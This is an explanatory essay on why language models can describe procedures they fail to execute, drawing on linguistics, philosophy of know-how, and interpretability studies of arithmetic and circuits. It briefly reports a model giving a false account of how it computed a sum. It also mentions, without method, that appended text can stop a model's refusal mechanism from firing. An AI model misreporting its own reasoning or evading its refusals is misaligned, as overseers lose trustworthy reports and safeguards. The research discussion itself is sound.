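# Formal and functional competence in language models: when a model can describe what it cannot do

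## What the distinction means and how the gap is measured

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People use it to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. Such a model can often state a rule, a procedure or a probability correctly and then fail to act in line with it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a target distribution in which answer A had a probability of 70 percent and answer B had 30 percent. When asked to describe the distribution, the model reported 0.70 and 0.30. When asked 200 separate times for a single answer drawn from it, the model returned A every time.

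This mismatch is the describing-doing gap. It matters because people routinely assume that someone who can explain a task well can also do it, and they assume the same of machines. Some researchers treat the gap as a case of the distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. Cognitive scientists drew that distinction for a different purpose, and it only partly fits the gap.

### Two kinds of linguistic competence

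Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, define formal linguistic competence as knowledge of the rules and statistical regularities of a language. English speakers who have it can tell that *blick*, unlike *bnick*, could be an English word. They use the plural verb in "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" comes just before it, and they accept "a beautiful five days in New York" but reject "a days".

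Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world. It draws on abilities that aren't specific to language: formal reasoning such as logic and arithmetic, knowledge of the world, keeping track of people and things as a story unfolds, and working out what others think or intend. Formal competence is enough to produce the sentence "You're 15, you can't go to a bar", but having good reason to say it also takes some knowledge of licensing laws and a small inference. Formal competence includes knowing what words mean and how they combine into the meaning of a sentence, while general conceptual knowledge, which people also use to understand pictures, counts as functional.

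The distinction was meant to prevent two bad inferences. One is that fluent text must come from a capable mind. The other is that a model that reasons poorly must also have a poor command of language, so that failing at multiplication is evidence that it has not learned English.

The argument for separating formal from functional competence comes from studies of the human brain. Functional MRI, which tracks brain activity while a person performs a task, shows that a network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people listen to, read or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument, read computer code, listen to music or think about someone else's state of mind. Logic, mathematics and code engage a different set of areas, the multiple demand network, even when the problem is given in words. This matters for language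 models because a text-only model receives every problem in words.

Patients provide stronger evidence than brain scans, because they can show that one ability survives without the other, while scans show only where activity occurs. Global aphasia, a severe language impairment that usually follows a stroke or degeneration, leaves people with little more than a small set of words, yet some of them still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and reason about cause and effect. Semantic dementia has roughly the reverse effect. People go on speaking but lose knowledge such as the usual colour of a pumpkin, even when tested with pictures.

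Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of 2023 had close to human-level formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. On BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, a model trained on about as much language as a child might hear scored 86 percent, compared with 89 percent for people. GPT-4 did well at arithmetic on small numbers and badly on large ones. On a test of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, performance fell below chance when someone in the story told the character where the moved object was, which undercut an earlier claim that models had mastered this ability.

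This is out of date as a description of current models. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) already noted in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that intensive training after the initial text-prediction stage had markedly improved reasoning, though they still saw functional competence as harder to learn. Mahowald and colleagues had not claimed that models that learn from text could never acquire functional competence. Their conceptual point, that a test of one competence is poor evidence about the other, does not depend on the scores.

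### Objections to the distinction

Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, answer that separate mechanisms in the adult brain do not show that language and thought are independent. Two systems can occupy different tissue in an adult and still have shaped each other as they developed. Syntax seems to constrain which kinds of thought people can express, and turning a concept into a word seems to change the concept. They also draw the opposite conclusion from the patients, taking the separation of these abilities in atypical brains as proof that typical brains integrate them.

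The developmental part of this is right, and Mahowald and colleagues accept much of it. They report that babies learn new categories more easily when the categories come with labels, and that adults who know particular number words are better at representing exact quantities. But their own argument depends only on the more modest claim that one ability can fail while the other keeps working, which the aphasia cases support. Reading the patients as proof of integration goes beyond the evidence, because abilities can be integrated in ordinary use and still be separable under damage. Leivada and colleagues have a stronger case when they object that the line between formal and functional competence blurs once semantics is considered.

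Another objection applies only to models. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, find the distinction useful but doubt that current tests can apply it. A person with aphasia can show thought without language, for instance by composing music, but a text-only model cannot, because every test of its reasoning is given and answered in language. A wrong answer may therefore reflect the wording of the question, and a right one may reflect some purely linguistic relation between question and answer. This objection is the more serious of the two for the describing-doing gap, because the model usually produces both the description and the act as text.

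A division in the brain may also have no counterpart in software. Hanna and colleagues looked for such a counterpart inside five language models and found mixed evidence. They take no position on whether the brain is divided this way, but note that other critics object to the reliance on MRI evidence or reject the separation of formal from functional language use.

### From language and thought to stating and doing

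Jang and colleagues call their result the KNOWS/DOES split and place it within what Mahowald and colleagues call formal and functional competence. Their other examples are models that gauge their own knowledge better than they can produce it, models that express well-judged uncertainty about outputs they cannot get right, and models that describe a procedure they fail to carry out. Jang and colleagues thus use the label for the difference between stating something and doing it, rather than for its original contrast between grammar and thought.

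The distinction between formal and functional competence differs from the distinction between describing a task and doing it. A model needs mathematical knowledge to give the steps of long division in the right order, and knowledge of the world to report how Americans answered a survey question. Both kinds of knowledge belong to functional competence as originally defined. Formal competence guarantees only well-made sentences, and a model with nothing else would fluently describe the wrong steps. So when a model describes a procedure correctly but then carries it out wrongly, much of the gap is between one part of functional competence that works and another that does not.

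Mahowald and colleagues report a case that does fit the original distinction. They find that models are sensitive to the form of sentences like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", yet can have trouble inferring that the semantics has improved when told that the syntax has. Neither task requires the model to describe anything. With grammar, the borrowed label can even be reversed. Writing a sentence with correct agreement is formal competence, while explaining the agreement rule calls on reasoning about language, so a model that writes well but explains badly has formal competence and lacks functional competence.

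The aphasia cases show that thought can survive the loss of language, but not that stating a procedure is separate from carrying it out, because stating it correctly already takes thought. Evidence that describing and executing are separate in a language model therefore has to come from the model itself.

### Knowing that and knowing how

A much closer precedent for the gap is an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), he imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he may still play stupidly. Ryle was arguing against the view, which he called intellectualism, that acting intelligently consists in consulting true propositions and then following them.

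The intellectualist can reply that the player never "really" knew the maxims and had only picked up verbal habits, like a schoolboy with his multiplication table. On this view, he would make the right move if he thought of the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle answers that a stupid player is unlikely to think of the right maxim, and that even if he did by luck, he might not see how to apply it. Giving him a second maxim about how to apply the first does not help, since he then has to apply that one as well, and so on without end. Ryle calls the dull reasoner "inefficient" rather than "ignorant", since a pupil can likewise accept an argument's premises, its conclusion, and the statement that the one follows from the other, and still not see that it follows.

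Philosophers have challenged this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle used "knowing that" narrowly, to mean considering recipes or other instructions in order to guide one's actions. Modern intellectualists rely on the point that a person may know a fact and act on it without first considering it in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates a problem for intellectualists with a swimming lesson. An instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner that this is a way the beginner could swim too. The beginner now knows a true proposition about how to swim but still cannot swim. Intellectualists reply that knowing how to swim is knowing such a proposition in a practical form, which the beginner lacks.

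Critics find the notion of a practical form obscure, or suspect that it reintroduces knowing how under another name. The philosopher Pavese offers the most concrete version, modeled on computer programs, in which representing a task practically means breaking it down into the smallest operations the system can execute. This version applies easily to language models. A model that writes out an algorithm in English has represented it in sentences, but those sentences may not correspond to operations the model can carry out.

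If a model can describe a task but not do it, a follower of Ryle would say it has the facts but lacks the skill, while an intellectualist would say it has the facts in the wrong form. Both expect the same behaviour, so the philosophical debate does not settle how to interpret the gap. Inability to perform also does not always mean a lack of know-how. Intellectualists cite a pianist who loses her arms and argue that she still knows how to play. Their opponents prefer to say that she keeps the general ability but has lost the means to exercise it.

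### Competence and performance

The word "competence" also invites a misleading comparison with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* defines competence as a speaker's knowledge of the language and performance as the actual use of language in concrete situations. Memory limits, distraction and slips all affect performance, so it mirrors competence only for an idealised speaker. The comparison would treat a model's correct description as competence and its failed act as performance.

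For Chomsky, a speaker's statements about his own language may be wrong, and a grammar aims to capture "what the speaker actually knows, not what he may report about his knowledge". Reporting is itself something speakers do, so on this view a model's description and its act are both performance, and a researcher has to infer the underlying competence from the two together. The glossary of Mahowald and colleagues also warns that they don't use "competence" in Chomsky's sense, because competence and performance are often difficult to separate in both people and models. Chomsky's idea of an excusable failure still carries over, in which the knowledge is intact but something goes wrong on the way to the output.

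### How a model turns scores into text

To see where something could go wrong on the way, it helps to know what happens when a model answers. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T),

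where z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is a setting called temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. A low temperature sharpens the probabilities and a high one flattens them; at zero, by convention, the software simply takes the token with the highest score. Only the differences between logits matter. With two candidate tokens and a temperature of 1, a difference of 0.85 gives a split of about 70 to 30. A difference of 5 gives the leading token 99.3 percent, and doubling the temperature brings that down only to 92.4. The randomness comes from the draw. The network's job is to supply the right odds.

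The kind of model tested also matters. Developers first train a base model only to predict text, so it continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers, preference training that favours the answers people like better, and reinforcement learning that rewards successful outputs. A model post-trained to follow instructions is called an instruction-tuned model. Mahowald and colleagues observe that formal skills appear in many models after text prediction alone, whereas functional skills often improve with further fine-tuning, so a finding about one kind of model may not hold for the other.

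Many models also write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use what it has already written. This is relevant to the gap between describing and doing because a model can describe how to do a task just before attempting it, like Ryle's player reciting a maxim as he makes a move.

### The paired test

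Experiments on the gap share a general form. For each item the researcher asks the model for the description (the rule, the procedure, the distribution), asks it separately for the act, and scores both. The measure that matters is the rate of failure among the items that the model described correctly:

gap = (items described correctly but not done correctly) / (items described correctly).

Comparing the two overall accuracies can hide a gap. Suppose a model describes 70 of 100 items correctly and also acts correctly on 70, so the accuracies are equal. If only 50 items are in both sets, the model failed to act correctly on 20 of the 70 it had described correctly, or 29 percent. It also failed on 10 of the 30 it had described wrongly, or 33 percent. Because these failure rates are so close, knowing that the model described an item correctly barely helps predict whether it will act correctly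 on it.

When the task is to sample from a distribution, no single output is right or wrong, so the researcher has to repeat the request many times and compare the proportions of outputs with the target. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the target is 70% A and 30% B, a model that always answers A scores ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

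The main confound is difficulty, because the two requests about the same item may not be equally hard. Long multiplication can be described in the same few sentences whether the numbers have three digits or thirty, but carrying it out takes more steps as the numbers get longer. A model that got each step right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would finish 70 steps without a mistake slightly less than half the time, even if it could describe the method flawlessly. The accumulation of small errors would be enough to explain its large gap on the paired test.

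A model may also describe a task well only because it has memorised similar text. Mahowald and colleagues caution that models memorise much of their training text, and that questions close to this text inflate the scores. Textbooks print procedures far more often than solutions to new problems, so memory is likely to help a model describe a procedure more than carry it out. At the extreme, the request already contains the answer. In the 70/30 case, the researchers had specified the proportions, so the model could describe them by doing little more than repeating the request.

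Jang and colleagues concede that describing is the easier task for current instruction-tuned models and write, "We treat this asymmetry as the point rather than a confound." That is fair for their practical purpose, because people who use models to simulate survey respondents rely on the harder request and need to know that an easier one works better. But it is not enough to explain why the act fails, because two tasks of unequal difficulty will produce a gap in almost any system, whatever its inner organisation.

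Researchers can hold the description fixed and vary the length of the act to see whether failures grow with the number of steps or appear even in the shortest cases. Van Dijk and colleagues point to studies of children's theory of mind, which typically add separate tasks to control for memory and general language ability. For models, they recommend running each item several times and in several wordings, and recording the model's confidence as well as whether it was right. They add that a failed test, which here could be of the description or the act, does not prove the ability is missing, because the test may be a poor way of drawing it out.

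### Doing without being able to say

A model may also be able to do something it cannot describe. This is common in people. Ryle mentions the sharp pupil who argues well but has never heard of formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ball players who shift their gaze ahead of a ball in flight to catch it, but believe they watch the ball the whole time. In language models, the obvious candidate is grammar, where Leivada and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave wrong reasons for its judgements. In the paired test, such cases appear as correct acts with wrong descriptions, which made up 20 of the 100 items in the example above. A study that looks only at correctly described items will miss them.

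What a model has in such a case is open to interpretation. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) borrows the idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it does not represent the rule explicitly but has an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and guides its behaviour. Behaving as if it followed the rule is not enough. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, so its correct answers alone do not show which rule, if either, it uses. To credit it with tacit knowledge, a researcher has to find the structure and show that changing it changes the behaviour.

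Budding's main example is an experiment in which researchers edited a model's stored association between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, replacing Paris with Berlin. In the model's later answers, walkers passed the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. This is good evidence of an internal structure with causal effects, but weaker evidence for a reversed gap, because a model can also state where the Eiffel Tower is. Demonstrating a reversed gap would require showing both that a structure guides what the model does and that the model fails to put the corresponding rule into words.

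## The view that describing and executing are separate inside the model

One explanation for the gap between describing and doing is that a model learns to explain a procedure and to carry it out as separate skills that nothing in the network connects. Zhang (2025) defends this view in *Comprehension Without Competence* with an example that had already gone viral. Asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, answered that 9.11 is larger and that 9.11 − 9.9 is 0.21. GPT-4o made the same mistake and cited software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Both models could still explain how to compare decimals by lining up the decimal points and comparing the digits from left to right. Zhang calls this condition "computational split-brain syndrome", by analogy with patients who can describe actions they cannot perform.

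The view is right that memorised textbook passages help a model describe a procedure more than carry it out. Zhang adds three claims. Two, about how models represent symbols and what their layers can compute, are meant to explain why execution fails. The third, about training, is meant to explain why a correct description doesn't help.

While explaining the method, Claude Sonnet 4 used 9.9 and 9.11 as its example and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater. Working through an example is executing the procedure, so the model got the same comparison right in one context and wrong in another. This is a problem for the view, because the split is between two cases of executing rather than between describing and executing.

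### How models represent numbers

A model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zhang's first claim is that an embedding averages over every context in which the token appears, so a symbol never gets a purely mathematical meaning. The string "9.11", for example, appears in articles about the attacks of 11 September, in software release notes and in arithmetic. LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small Meta model from 2023, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day", "remembrance" and "tragedy", but continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Its embeddings also put numbers out of order. "10" was closer to "1" (0.20) than to "9" (0.55) by cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

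This evidence comes from the first stage of processing or from prompts without arithmetic. The prompt "9.11 is a" has no sign that the number is a decimal, so a date is a sensible continuation. Later layers revise each token's representation using the words around it, and a question about which decimal is larger provides the context that "9.11 is a" lacks.

A model can also represent a number digit by digit, rather than as a point on a number line. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) found that when Llama 3 8B added several numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got a single digit wrong. When it compared numbers below 1,000 that differed in one digit, it was right 92 to 97 percent of the time, depending on which digit differed. That accuracy is far from perfect, but the schoolbook method of comparing decimals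 relies on this kind of digit-by-digit representation.

### What the layers can compute

Each layer of a transformer, the network design behind most language models, has two main parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens by taking weighted averages, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. Zhang's second claim concerns this division of labour. Given "43 × 78 =", attention can collect the two numbers and the operation, but an average of what is already there cannot contain 3354. The feed-forward network has to produce the answer. In the version Zhang analyses, it computes

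FFN(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where the W's and b's are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A function of this kind is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides its inputs into regions and behaves like ax + by + c within each one. Multiplication doesn't behave like that anywhere. The mixed second derivative of xy is 1, while that of any linear function is 0, so no such network can multiply all real numbers exactly. Zhang concludes that training has to fall back on storing patterns that link particular problems to particular answers.

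The theorem is correct, but it doesn't fully support Zhang's argument. A model writes numbers as digits, and multiplying digit by digit takes only a table of one hundred products and a way of carrying. A piecewise linear function can match any finite table exactly. The theorem also doesn't apply to the opening example, because picking the larger of two numbers is piecewise linear: max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). LLaMA2, which Zhang used for most of the measurements, has a different feed-forward network that multiplies two signals together. Zhang acknowledges that the analysis may not apply to designs without ReLU.

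Zhang's supporting experiment tracked LLaMA-2-7B's internal state layer by layer during arithmetic. Similarity to the final state rose gradually from about 0.07 to about 0.48 for both multiplication and addition. The same gradual rise would appear whether the network assembled memorised patterns or ran an algorithm in stages.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reviews several studies of what models have learned, which found evidence of both narrow rules and general procedures. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama-3 does arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each of which works only for a limited range of numbers, much as Zhang would expect. But Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it first computes 8 + 6 = 14 and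 then converts 14 to February. Looking up a memorised answer would not require this intermediate sum, so ordinary training can evidently produce some general procedures.

### Whether instructions reach execution

The third claim separates describing from executing. During training, a model predicts the next token of an explanation the same way it predicts the next token of a finished sum. According to Zhang, nothing in this objective makes the explanation control how the model does the sum, even when the two appear side by side in a textbook.

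To look for the separation inside a model, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an explanation of the procedure ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts..."), a bare equation ("56 × 76 = 4256"), and a short story that included the result, about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. Zhang ran them through LLaMA2-7B-chat and plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, a method that reduces long lists of numbers to points in two dimensions. The explanations formed clusters well away from the equations and the stories.

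A t-SNE plot is designed to keep near neighbours together but can badly distort the distances between clusters, so the plot alone is weak evidence. Zhang also measured distances between the average embeddings without reducing their dimensions, and the explanations were again separate from the other two forms. The larger problem is that the equation and the story both report a finished calculation and its answer, while the explanation is a set of instructions. Any model that represents what a text is about should separate the explanation from the other two, even if it follows its own instructions perfectly. The model was also reading completed answers in this experiment, not working them out. To show that the explanation has no influence on the calculation, a researcher would have to change the model's representation of the procedure and find that its answers stayed the same.

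### What writing out the steps changes

Zhang's own multiplication tests are better evidence, and they count against a complete separation. Three models multiplied pairs of 5-digit and 10-digit numbers without tools. In one condition, they had to answer directly. In another, they worked in writing through a correct step-by-step breakdown that Zhang supplied.

| Share correct (Zhang) | 5 digits, direct | 5 digits, with steps | 10 digits, direct | 10 digits, with steps |
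|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The breakdown into steps raised Claude's score on 5-digit problems from about one in ten to perfect, which is evidence that instructions can guide execution. GPT-4o got at least 95 percent of the individual steps right at that length but added the partial results wrongly in 19 of 20 problems. Claude and Gemini also failed at this addition when the numbers had 10 digits. When Zhang removed the restrictions, the models passed the multiplication to a calculator or similar tool and got it right. Similarly, models that fail to list the moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle can write a program that lists them.

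One theoretical reason written steps help is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it has to produce a token, however long the problem is. Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and asks for their final order. Each shuffle acts on the result of the previous one, so a long enough series will require more sequential operations than the layers can perform. If the model writes down the order after each shuffle, that order becomes part of its input, and the model can use another full pass through its layers to work out the next one.

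Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a formal version of this claim in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They measure a problem's difficulty by the size of the Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates, needed to solve it. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with fixed depth and polynomial size. With T written steps, and embeddings whose length grows with the logarithm of the input length, some transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, each written step records the output of one gate for later steps to use.

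Comparing two numbers and adding them are both in AC⁰, but multiplying numbers of unlimited length is not. The theory therefore gives Zhang some support on long multiplication in a single pass, but none on the 9.11 example. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) explains that a chain of written steps adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and considerably more if it grows in proportion to the input length.

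The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Li and colleagues trained transformers on tasks like the cup problem. Those that wrote intermediate steps succeeded with only a few layers, while those that answered directly needed many layers or failed. This suggests that training can find such weights, but these networks were trained on large amounts of synthetic data for a single task, so a general-purpose model can still go wrong at any step.

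Zhang responds to the theorem by calling a chain of thought "compensatory rather than curative", because it works around the weakness of a single pass without removing it. The single pass does remain weak, but few people would say that someone who needs pencil and paper for long multiplication cannot carry out the procedure. Zhang deliberately leaves tools and extended reasoning out of the analysis, and considers it likely but untested that models trained to reason at length face similar limits. The impossibility claim is then reduced to a limit on how much a model can do before it writes anything down.

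### The 9.11 error in other models

Writing out steps helps only if the steps are correct. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), the small model Qwen2.5-7B was comparing 9.11 with 9.8. It wrote that the whole-number parts were equal, then that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. The model described the wrong method, so this isn't a case of knowing the right one and failing to apply it. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such errors to tokenization. Many models split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", which can lead them to compare 11 with 9.

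Tokenization cannot fully explain the error, though, because the error can come and go while the numbers stay the same. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct always chose 9.11 over 9.8 when the prompt had a question-and-answer layout, and nearly always did so in its standard chat layout. In a plainer layout it was always right. Sandoval then copied the attention pattern in the tenth of the model's 32 layers from a successful run into a failing one, and the answer became correct. Copying in the other direction produced the error.

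The intervention makes this better evidence about mechanism than a plot of embeddings, but the result is narrow. Sandoval ran each test 1,000 times at temperature 0, but the output should be nearly the same each time at that setting, so the repetition adds little. Of four other pairs of decimals, three caused no error to repair, and the repair failed on the fourth. Still, at least for 9.8 and 9.11, the network could reach the right answer in a single pass, and whether it did depended on the layout of the prompt.

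All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small. The tests explain how the error arose in those models, but they don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 compare decimals.

### A correct answer with the wrong explanation

The best evidence for separation comes from a 2025 study in which researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's computation using units that are easier to interpret, only a few of which are active at once. This let them map how the units affected one another in producing the answer.

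According to Queloz and Beckmann, the map showed that one route through the network used stored associations between sums and answers to estimate a total of around 92. Another used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to establish that the answer ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. But when asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and then add the tens.

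The model gave the correct answer and described a correct method, but it had used a different one, as Zhang's third claim predicts. A model can learn to add from examples and learn to explain addition from textbooks, and the two methods need not match. The map only approximates the original network, but it would have to be badly wrong to show two such different routes if the model were using a carrying procedure.

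The addition case is less helpful on whether a description can guide execution, because Claude gave its explanation after it had the answer. A model that writes the ones, the carry and the tens before it answers can build on them. The case therefore supports a fairly modest version of the view, in which the two skills can develop separately and a model's account of its method may be false, but not the stronger version, in which the two skills cannot be joined.

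### Comparing circuits inside models

The search by Hanna and colleagues for separate formal and functional mechanisms is the closest existing test of whether describing and executing use separate machinery. They gave five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters five formal tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of an invented word, and five functional tasks, such as recalling capital cities and tracking which object is in which box.

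For each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to perform the task. In the agreement task, a model is given "The keys on the cabinet" and should continue with "are". The researchers recorded the network's activity on the altered phrase "The key on the cabinet" and substituted it everywhere outside the candidate circuit. If the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit was enough to perform the task. They kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least 85 percent of the model's performance. These circuits contained, on average, between 0.7 and 3 percent of all connections, depending on the task.

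They compared the circuits in two ways. The first was overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If grammar had its own region, the circuits for formal tasks should have overlapped heavily. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks, and 0.11 for mixed pairs. By this measure, grammar had no distinct region.

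The second comparison ran one task's circuit on another task and calculated

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the whole model's score, m_C is its score with only the borrowed circuit intact, and m_∅ is its score on fully altered input. A value of 1 means that the borrowed circuit does the job completely, and 0 means that it contributes nothing. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 or 0.05 across the two groups, depending on the direction. The numbers are small, but when the researchers built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections, the formal tasks grouped together more clearly. Circuits for formal tasks thus do somewhat similar work without sharing many parts.

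None of the ten tasks involves describing a procedure, so the study doesn't test Zhang's view directly. It does show that low overlap means little on its own. Even in Llama-3, arithmetic and a task that requires a later year than the one given had no special overlap, though both involve the size of numbers. If most pairs of tasks use largely different connections, it would be unremarkable to find that explaining a method and applying it do too. A direct test would run the circuit for one on the other, but circuit methods work best when the answer is a single token, and an explanation is much longer.

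Finding two circuits in a model does not prove that it has two skills, because one skill can have several circuits. Queloz and Beckmann report that Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, for the circuit behind a single task, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. In twenty searches, they found several circuits with little overlap, each sufficient for the task.

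### Many mechanisms and one answer

Queloz and Beckmann build a general account on findings like these. In their account, a model's outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, which may support, duplicate or drown out one another. They call this polyphony. They compare the model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel, which corresponds to a layer of the model, reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own. The notes correspond to the information that passes between layers. Some jurors are experts and others go by a witness's manner. Nobody presides, but on the last day the jury must still deliver a single verdict.

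On this view, a model may well use different mechanisms to explain a task and to perform it. Researchers have to determine for each task whether it does and how well the mechanisms work together. A wrong answer can then have at least four causes.

The model may lack circuitry that could perform the task, which is how Zhang interprets most failures. Or it may have the circuitry but not use it. For example, adding certain strings of text to a dangerous request can keep a model's refusal mechanism from activating.

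A third possibility is that the model uses the right circuitry but misapplies it. Vafa and colleagues trained a small model to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis. Some of its routes implied streets that cannot exist, so the researchers concluded that it had not learned the map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later recovered an accurate map from the same model's internal activity. The model made errors because its mechanism for locating the taxi on the map became unreliable on unusually long trips and forced detours.

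A fourth possible cause is that other mechanisms override circuitry that is working correctly. Rai and colleagues studied models that failed to balance parentheses and found that less reliable mechanisms had overridden reliable ones. When they amplified the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 percent. Queloz and Beckmann also mention a fifth cause, too little computation before the answer, which fits the failures at direct multiplication.

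Each of these causes can lead to the same wrong token, so the answer alone doesn't show which one produced it. A correct explanation before the failure, as when GPT-4o explains a rhyme scheme and then breaks it, shows that some mechanism can produce the rule, but not why the model failed to apply it. The cause matters in practice because missing circuitry calls for more basic training, while circuitry that is inactive, misapplied or overridden may need only post-training, and a shortage of computation calls for more room to reason.

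Most of this evidence comes from small models, because researchers cannot yet trace the largest ones in full. Queloz and Beckmann reply that partial evidence about a specific task is often enough. Researchers can gather some of it without looking inside the network. If a model fails a comparison in one layout but passes it in another, or fails when it answers at once but succeeds when it writes out the steps, it has the means to produce the right answer. To tell the remaining causes of the failure apart, researchers have to intervene inside the network, as Sandoval did on the tenth layer.

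## The view that the knowledge is sound and only its execution fails

Models can succeed at a task when they write out the steps, which suggests another explanation for why they fail at procedures they can describe. On this view, a correct description is good evidence that the model knows the procedure, and the failure happens during execution, when the model loses its place, makes a slip or stops too soon. This explanation extends to models Chomsky's idea that speakers can know a language and still make mistakes in using it.

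Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state the view most exactly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order), knowledge (information about the steps and how to combine them) and execution (carrying out the steps). A model that plans a ten-step calculation correctly but gets the seventh step wrong has failed only at execution. They think researchers have often mistaken such failures for an inability to reason, perhaps because execution looks mundane. People who have learned a task usually carry it out reliably and even improve with practice.

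This view makes different predictions from Zhang's view that reliable execution is impossible for this kind of network. If the knowledge is sound, a model should do single steps well and fail more often as the task gets longer. It should also improve when given more room to work, even if it learns nothing new about the task.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. Sinha and colleagues define the horizon length as the number of steps at which this chance falls below a chosen level s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H · ln(p) = ln(s), and so

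H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For even odds, s is 0.5. The table applies the formula to three levels of accuracy. Its last column uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks take at least 1,023.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with even odds | Chance of completing the ten-disk puzzle |
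|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 69 | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 36% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 90% |

A test of single steps would hardly distinguish these three models, yet one almost never finishes the puzzle and another nearly always does. When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, the horizon (the number of steps a model can complete with 50% probability) is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is.

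The formula also shows how a constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If a model has the same chance of error on every move and solves the 8-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, half the time, it would solve the 5-disk puzzle 92 percent of the time and the 10-disk puzzle only 6 percent of the time.

Real models don't meet the formula's assumptions. Some correct their mistakes, which lengthens the horizon, and some make more mistakes as they go on, which shortens it. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, and their experiments show that accuracy per step does not stay constant.

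### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

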